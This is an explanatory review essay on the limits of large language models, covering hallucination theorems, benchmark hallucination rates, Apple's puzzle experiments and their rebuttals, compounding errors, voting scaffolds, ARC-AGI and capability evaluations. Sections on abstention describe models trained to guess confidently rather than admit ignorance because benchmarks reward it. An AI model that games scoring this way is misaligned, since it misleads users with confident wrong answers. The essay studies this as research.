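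The theorem is more informative as a result about learning, because it shows that no single training procedure ends up right for every possible ground truth. But the real world has only one ground truth, and the proof does not show that LLMs must fail on it. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but that argument does not show this either.

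They do name some real tasks that are too hard for current LLMs in general. One is to list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so an LLM whose running time grows only polynomially with *n* cannot list them all once *n* is large enough. For *n* = 100 the list has more than 10³⁰ entries, and no person or computer could write it out in practice either. Other examples, such as deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target, are too hard for such models only if P ≠ NP.

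Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem about all computable LLMs does not apply to a model that receives outside information, for instance from a database or search engine. They call it a direct corollary that LLMs without such aids "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". This is not a corollary, because whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how high it is.

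### Facts that appear only once

Storing a birthday takes very little computation, so the diagonal argument does not explain why LLMs get birthdays wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for first author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation is statistical and extends a bound from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It applies to base models, the networks produced by pretraining, and to arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nothing else known about the person helps to guess.

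Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items that occur only once estimates the chance that the next item from the same source will be new. So about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If the training text nearly always gives a date, a base model that imitates it will give one for these people too, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate is therefore about 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

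The number of people who appear once is used here to estimate how many are missing altogether. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once.

The exact theorem has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that state a fact appearing only once, *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. If *s* is 20% and *δ* is zero, the bound comes to 18% for a hundred million birthday statements, but to less than 8% for a million. The "at least 20%" that Kalai and colleagues give in their own example is thus an approximation for very large samples.

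A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. The condition on *δ* is weaker. It groups together all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*W*, and compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes the difference towards zero, because while there is any difference, scaling these probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

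The proof rests on the idea that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Any base model can be used as a truth detector by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*W*. Kalai and colleagues test this detector on an equal mix of true and false statements, and prove that the model's error rate is at least about twice the detector's. In the birthday example, the detector rejects the true dates of the unseen people. These dates make up 20% of the true statements, or 10% of the whole mix, and doubling that gives 20% again.

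*Innovation* (2026) reviews the earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala and separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often, which needs stronger assumptions. In one version, the bound becomes vacuous when the training text is too large relative to the number of statements it leaves out, and Kalai and Vempala had to assume more about the probabilities to remove this dependence.

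Language models can also make errors when no facts are missing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. The training text contained plenty of spelling, so the researchers attribute V3's mistake to the model being poorly suited to the task.

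### What abstention changes

A model that answers "I don't know" about everyone it has not read about makes no errors on birthdays. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly calibrated. For these people, it puts all its probability on a reply that the training text hardly ever contains. In the example, *δ* rises to about 0.2 and the lower bound falls to zero.

Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system still hallucinates by Xu and colleagues' formal definition, because "I don't know" differs from the one correct answer. But Xu and colleagues also write that an LLM that never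 answers will never hallucinate, so part of the disagreement is about what "hallucinate" means. They add that a model which answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. The model could still be right in our world.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, because the model no longer has to imitate text. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even guessing a birthday at random has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. A search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has the better expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

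They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A mistake costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, which does not fit its own formula.) Even at the 50% threshold, a random birthday would now lose almost a full point on average.

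This explanation of why hallucinations persist is mainly an argument from incentives. Kalai and colleagues support it with the survey of benchmarks and with OpenAI's data on GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results would test the explanation directly.

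### Measured rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and withheld answers. This estimates how often a model guesses when it does not know.

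Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rates it listed were 4% each, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The next lowest was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which is about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, so a model can evidently be good at abstaining without knowing very much.

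A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered 79% of the questions correctly and had the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Of the roughly 21 questions in every 100 that it didn't answer correctly, it got about 12 wrong and gave no full answer to about 9, so its hallucination rate was roughly 57%. A model that answered only 20% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 4% would make about 3 errors per 100 questions but leave more than three quarters of the questions without a full answer.

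The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the drop must therefore come from the model abstaining more often. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing depends on training, though the figures do not show what OpenAI changed. They also come from an older set of questions, so they are not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

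None of these numbers can be used to test the proofs. The diagonal argument is compatible with any hallucination rate above zero. The bound based on facts that appear once in the training text applies to base models, but these numbers come from finished products. To check the bound, one would also need to know how often each fact appeared in that text.

### The Ingenia theorem

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They wrote that they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning roughly that the time required grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Their result, the Ingenia theorem, is named after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build such a system from human data under ideal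 conditions. Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) restates the proof and criticises it.

The engineer's problem is called AI-by-Learning. She can draw samples from a distribution *D*, and each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given length *K*, such that

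Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the size of the description of *s*. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. The margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*. The program thus has to beat random choice only by a small margin, and the engineer's method need not find such a program every time.

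The proof is a reduction, showing that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, that theorists have good reason to think is intractable. Each sample in Perfect-vs-Chance consists of a string of *n* bits and a label, 0 or 1. We know in advance that either some efficient program of at most a given length predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that length beats a coin toss by more than a tiny margin. The task is to find out which is true.

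The learning method could be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving it the samples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. It will find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, but cannot if only coin-toss programs exist. Testing its output on fresh samples then shows which case holds. Van Rooij and colleagues take the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance from a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara on the NP-hardness of learning programs. Their conclusion that AI-by-Learning has no efficient solution therefore depends on the common belief that NP-hard problems have none.

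Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of *D* changes. In the description of the problem, it is the distribution of human situations and behaviours, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one whose labels come from a cryptographic function. A method that learns from human data could still fail on those labels, and then it would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn from every such distribution, and Guerzhoy points out that theorists have known this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

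He also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that machines can in fact learn. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The argument would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

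Guerzhoy points out that people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper to follow an algorithm. This is a reply to a possible defence of the proof, that human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases because the data may contain the results of arbitrary algorithms. If the data include what people write down, learning may become easier, as it did when Bai and colleagues' small transformer learned multiplication from examples with intermediate steps. Without those notes, the problem may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. Nobody can learn to do that, but this is no obstacle to human-like AI.

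A repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Image-recognition networks learn well partly because their design suits the structure of natural images, and some other design might suit human behaviour.

These objections defeat the proof as Guerzhoy restates it, but they do not refute its conclusion, and he doesn't claim to show that learning human-level intelligence is feasible. The theorem's low standard for success also gives reason to doubt that it describes real human data. LLMs already produce replies that a person might have written, and they do so far more often than a program that picks text at random. This does not contradict the theorem but, as with the TC⁰ bound, the difficulty might appear only at sizes that never arise in practice.

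### From theorems to general claims about scale

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, try to combine impossibility results with experimental findings. They name five limits that they think greater scale cannot remove: hallucination, poor use of long inputs, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and poor coordination of images with text. Their theorems on computability and learning concern hallucination, and their practical conclusions go well beyond those theorems.

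| Mathematical result | Practical conclusion in the paper | What the conclusion still needs |
|---|---|---|
| For any list of models, some ground truth contradicts each of them | Hallucination-free LLMs are impossible | Evidence that the constructed truth resembles the questions people ask |
| A program that always answers yes or no will be wrong infinitely often about which programs halt | Everyday questions such as "Will this loop terminate?" inherit the impossibility | A reason why a model could not decide the easy cases and decline the rest |
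| A model of fixed size cannot reproduce every possible function | Models will make errors on arbitrary facts such as dates | An estimate of how many facts a given model can store, with and without a database |

The halting result has a short proof. If an LLM made only finitely many mistakes about which programs halt, adding a finite table of corrections would produce a program that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The proof assumes that the LLM answers every question. A system that answered only when it had found a valid proof would never be wrong, but it would leave some questions unanswered.

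Two of the printed proofs contain mistakes. To show that every model makes infinitely many errors, Mohsin and colleagues choose which model to contradict on question *k* by taking the remainder of *k* divided by *k* + 1. This remainder is always *k*, so their construction guarantees only one error per model. The result is still true, and Xu and colleagues prove it correctly.

The mistake in their theorem on sample size does more damage. The theorem concerns *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts. It states that to learn them with an error rate of at most *ε*, and with a probability of at most *q* that the learning fails, one needs on the order of

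(*m*/*ε*²) × log(*m*/*q*)

training examples. The proof takes a number of examples that would be sufficient and treats it as necessary. Suppose each example correctly states one fact, picked at random with equal chances. Then *m* × ln(*m*/*q*) examples are enough to cover every fact with the required probability, and a model that simply memorises them makes no errors at all. For a million facts and a 5% risk of failure, this comes to about 17 million examples. With an error rate of 1%, the formula in the theorem gives about 170 billion, up to a constant factor. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that no feasible training corpus would be large enough for millions of rare facts, but their proof does not support this. Rare facts are hard for the reason that Kalai and colleagues identified: the training text may not mention them at all.

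Mohsin and colleagues also argue that errors in the training text keep the hallucination rate above some minimum, however much text there is. They say that 2–3% of the claims in common web collections are demonstrably false. A base model that reproduces claims in proportion to their frequency would repeat such errors. But a model that gives the most common version of each fact can do better, provided that the false versions are scattered and do not outnumber the true one.

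None of these theorems implies the paper's unifying principle, that "LLM failures scale with capability". The principle is about how models change as they improve, and GPT-6 Astra is evidence against it. That model answered slightly more questions correctly than its predecessor, and when it lacked an answer, it guessed about half the time, while its predecessor almost always guessed.

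## Controlled tests that look for failures

Unlike the proofs about hallucination, experiments can identify the ordinary tasks on which a particular model fails. But a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell why the model failed, so a controlled test changes one feature of a task, such as its length, its wording or an irrelevant detail, while keeping the required skill the same. If accuracy drops, the change probably caused it.

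Millière and Buckner describe a simple example from research on grammar. Researchers give a model the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability, because "cabinet" is singular. Modern language models usually give "are" the higher probability, which suggests that they are sensitive to the structure of the sentence.

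### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a team at Apple applied the method to task length in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules, rather than ordinary mathematics tests, because models may have seen the test questions in training. On AIME, an American school competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 but models did worse, as one would expect if the models had already seen the 2024 questions.

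| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
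| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the stacks |

Most of the experiments compared models that write a long chain of thought with closely related models that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some experiments included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. A program checked every move.

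On the smallest puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the others or better, and used fewer tokens. The chain of thought helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. Near the point where accuracy fell, the models also started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

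Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it made an error after about four moves in River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. They concluded that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

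### The replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection is that Apple gave models a zero for failing to solve unsolvable versions of the River Crossing puzzle. Apple's boat held three people, and with a boat that size the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

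Apple's revised paper omits these cases. It explains that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem, and that the models had mostly failed at three pairs anyway. But not every model failed that early, even in 2025. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple used for three pairs, and it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

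Lawsen's second objection was that the models ran out of space. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. Apple has since dropped all cases above 12 disks. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse there. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some of the failures, but Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that was only shortening its answer would have stopped there without making an illegal move.

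Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had difficulty from four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, and that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. The programs show that the models can produce the method, though perhaps from memory. That is enough for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, but it doesn't show whether the models can carry out the method step by step themselves.

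### How small slips add up

With ten disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and that its mistakes are independent of one another. Its chance of a perfect run is then 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The same calculation for other sizes and error rates gives these chances of a perfect run:

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
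|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% | 66% |

Each additional disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, its accuracy on the whole puzzle would fall steeply between five and eight disks, even though it was as good at the last move as at the first.

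This weakens the common argument that genuine reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles grow, whereas pattern matching would collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) adopted that hypothesis in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, which extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They again found high accuracy on small puzzles and sudden drops on larger ones. But they also give the formula used above and note that it produces a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi. They define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point. Their results show that these models fail on large puzzles without tools, but the shape of the curve does not show why.

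### Telling slips from a missing ability

One way to separate the two is to test repetition alone. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models could do a single step almost perfectly.

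If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the length at which its chance of a perfect run falls to *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the whole sum at once, models that answered directly completed no more than about six steps. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. If the errors were independent, the last two figures would correspond to about 99.95% and 99.99% accuracy per step, a difference that a short test would hardly detect.

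The errors were not always independent, though. In a version where the words arrived one at a time, models without a chain of thought became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and the more they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier total was wrong. So part of the apparent limit on length came from a tendency to make more errors after seeing earlier ones, and a different kind of training largely removed that tendency in these models.

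Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text, and that the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters: *r*, a rate of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

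accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose that accuracy is 50% at a certain length. The formula then gives 94% at half that length and 16% at twice that length, whereas independent errors would give 71% and 25%. Accumulated noise can therefore produce an even sharper drop than the table above, which makes the 36% an illustration of how errors compound rather than an estimate for any real model.

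Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. One task was the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They relabelled the disks at random so that memorised solutions would not help, and supplied a simple rule for finding the next move. Accuracy collapsed, as it had in Apple's experiment, and followed the predicted curve. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure, so they suspect the model had been using different methods for problems of different lengths.

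This account also fits an experiment that Shojaee and colleagues offer in their own defence. To test whether the failures came from random choices between tokens, they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. It still collapsed at eight disks, where normal sampling had given 18% accuracy. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but noise inside the network would remain.

If a model knows how to make each move and makes only occasional mistakes, checking every move should let it finish the puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At each step, several fresh copies of a language model proposed a move, using only the information needed for that step. The system discarded answers in a suspicious format and accepted a move once it had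 *k* more votes than any other. The complete solution contained no errors, and fairly small models without a long chain of thought were good enough.

Voting works so well because the errors have to coincide. If a copy is right with probability *p* and all the wrong copies agree with one another, the vote goes wrong with a probability of

(1 − *p*)ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

At *p* = 99%, a lead of three votes gives about one error in a million moves, and the whole run succeeds about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises the success rate to 99%. The method needs *p* to be above one half, because below that, more votes make the wrong answer more likely.

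In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found both situations in Apple's puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step for up to 12 disks, so voting could correct the errors. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but at a few hard ones o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, as was GPT-5.2 on larger boards, so voting could not help there. These failures look much more like a missing ability, but the hard steps differed from model to model, and GPT-5.2 could get through some of them when it started a few moves earlier.

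Pushkin and Abbé used this to design a better scaffold. When the votes disagreed, the model worked out the next eight moves and the system combined forecasts made from neighbouring positions. On a 195-move puzzle with 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero with simple voting to 76% with the new scaffold.

The Tower of Hanoi failures thus look mostly like slips in carrying out a known procedure. Models also make some systematic errors in Checker Jumping, but even those depend on the model and on where it starts. Neither puzzle supports the claim that LLMs cannot reason. But Apple did find a real limit on the unaided models of early 2025, one that mattered to anyone planning to rely on such a model for hundreds of unchecked steps.

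### Altered sums and one-way facts

Two older experiments changed the content of a task instead of its length. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school-level problems from GSM8K into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. The strongest models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and the altered problems, while weaker models lost several points.

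Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, GPT-4o fell to 63%, and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell from 84% to 18%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 95% to 77%.

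Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. That general claim looks much weaker now that models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The narrower finding about distraction may still apply to some models, because a system that can prove theorems can still misread a question. The models may also have treated the remark as a hint, since school problems rarely include irrelevant information.

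Language models that have learned "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This gap might arise because far more has been written about celebrities than about their parents, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", where A was a name. When asked about B, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

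The models had no such difficulty when the fact was in the prompt, so they could infer "B is A" from "A is B". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) attributes the reversal curse to training that always predicts from left to right. BERT, which learns from the words on both sides of a gap, does not have it. Adding reversed sentences to the training data reduces the problem, and using a search engine can get around it. Today's LLMs still learn mainly by predicting the next token, so the problem probably persists for rare facts that their training text states in only one order.

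### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests have changed since François Chollet published the first in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules are meant to be easy for people to work out, but not to match examples a machine has memorised.

GPT-3 solved none of these puzzles. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% using a very large amount of computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, later estimated the cost at $4,500 per puzzle. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 96% at $7.17 per puzzle.

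The foundation had meanwhile released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that require several interacting rules. The leading models first scored in the low single digits. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 84.6% at $13.62 per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number people need. At launch, the leading models scored below 1%.

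Current models will score low on a test built around their failures, so a low score at launch is weak evidence of a lasting limit. The series is more useful as a record of how long each kind of difficulty lasted. The first version remained difficult for about five years and the second for less than one, so the third version's launch scores are a poor guide to models released since then. The falling costs also matter, because a model that can solve a puzzle only by spending thousands of dollars is too expensive for most practical uses.

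### Which weaknesses recur

Song and colleagues survey hundreds of findings like these, mostly on models from 2023 to 2025. They call a failure "fundamental" when it seems to come from the design or training of LLMs and appears across many tasks. They include failures in counting, arithmetic and combining separate facts, as well as sensitivity to the order and wording of information. They also report that models repeatedly have trouble reasoning about people's beliefs and physical space.

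Such a label can quickly become outdated, as it has in arithmetic. The survey describes models that fail as the numbers get longer, especially at multiplication. But GPT-5 overcame most of that difficulty on 15-digit numbers by reasoning at length, and DeepSeek-R1 overcame a letter-counting problem in the same way. These weaknesses persist mainly when a model has to answer immediately or when the input is very long.

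Work that requires many dependent steps remains difficult for models, even with tools. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests models on 77 long tasks at a computer's command line, such as reconstructing a piece of software. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 37 of them, or 48%, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32. In runs that lasted at least 40 steps, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands in the first 40 steps repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's. These tasks are far harder than moving disks and differ from each other in many ways at once, so the scores measure a current weakness but don't isolate its cause.

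There is better evidence about what causes failures on images and video. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz et al., 2026) divided ten complex tasks into 46 smaller steps and tested 12 frontier models that accept images. The models answered each question with no help, then with the correct answers to the earlier steps, and then with wrong ones. On questions that required higher-level reasoning, correct earlier answers raised average accuracy from 41% to 72%. More than half of the apparent reasoning errors therefore came from earlier mistakes, such as misjudging the camera's position. On questions about space and time, 72–75% of the errors remained even with correct earlier answers, so the models seem to be weak at the step itself.

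It is hard to explain in these terms why even wrong earlier answers improved the results of 10 of the 12 models on the reasoning questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer can still show a model how to approach the problem. If so, the correct answers may also have helped partly by suggesting a method.

The survey's evidence on how well models understand other people's beliefs is older. GPT-4 struggled with some tests that young children pass. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard versions but could still fail after small changes to the story. These two models date from 2024, and performance changed so quickly between the two generations that the remaining failures may no longer occur.

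Software can now look for weaknesses in language models. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, used one language model to study another's mistakes, guess what they had in common and write new questions to test the guess. They found hundreds of patterns. OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance, was more likely to accept a false statement if the prompt repeated it. Questions written to make a strong model fail generally made weaker ones fail too, which suggests that many weaknesses are shared. But the system keeps only the questions that the target model gets wrong, so the results show what kinds of failure exist but not how often users will encounter them.

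### What a fair comparison with people needs

Many of these experiments are persuasive because we assume a person would not make the same mistake. That assumption needs testing, and the people and the model should get the same chance to understand the task. For example, earlier studies had found that language models were worse than people at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice with feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, and a large model did better than the people had.

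People and models should also have comparable aids. Few people could recite 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without a mistake if they could not use the disks or a piece of paper. A chain of thought gives a model something like paper, and a program gives it something like a calculator. A test can reasonably allow either, but it has to give people the equivalent. The number of steps matters too, because people usually get better as they repeat a task, whereas models without a chain of thought got worse in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. A model could therefore outperform a person over ten steps but do worse over a thousand.

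The human score also depends on whether it describes the whole panel or the average participant. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of its human panel, which gives a human score of 100%. The average participant solved about 60%. Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% is below the panel's score and well above the average participant's. The foundation put the cost of the human panel at $17 per puzzle, slightly more than the model's.

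Finally, the choice of questions can determine whether people or the model score higher. If researchers search for questions that a model gets wrong and then give them to people, people will nearly always do better. The model would have the advantage if researchers instead searched for questions that people get wrong, of which there are many. Song and colleagues note that LLMs share several well-known human biases, such as being swayed by the first number they see and by how a choice is described. A model's mistake on a question that exploits those biases is not evidence that it lacks something people have.

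## Measuring the most a model can do

Tests like Apple's puzzles measure how well a model does under conditions the testers chose. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how well it could do under the best conditions anyone might find. A test result gives only a minimum for this. If a model solves 40% of a set of programming problems, it can solve at least that many and might solve more with a better prompt or more time.

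*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether a model could have done better. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin above them. A model's failure on a test is still evidence that it lacks the capability, and researchers can partly measure how strong that evidence is.

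### What a hundred failures show

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and never succeeds. If its chance of success per attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so with 95% confidence the success rate is below about 3%. For *n* failures in a row, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

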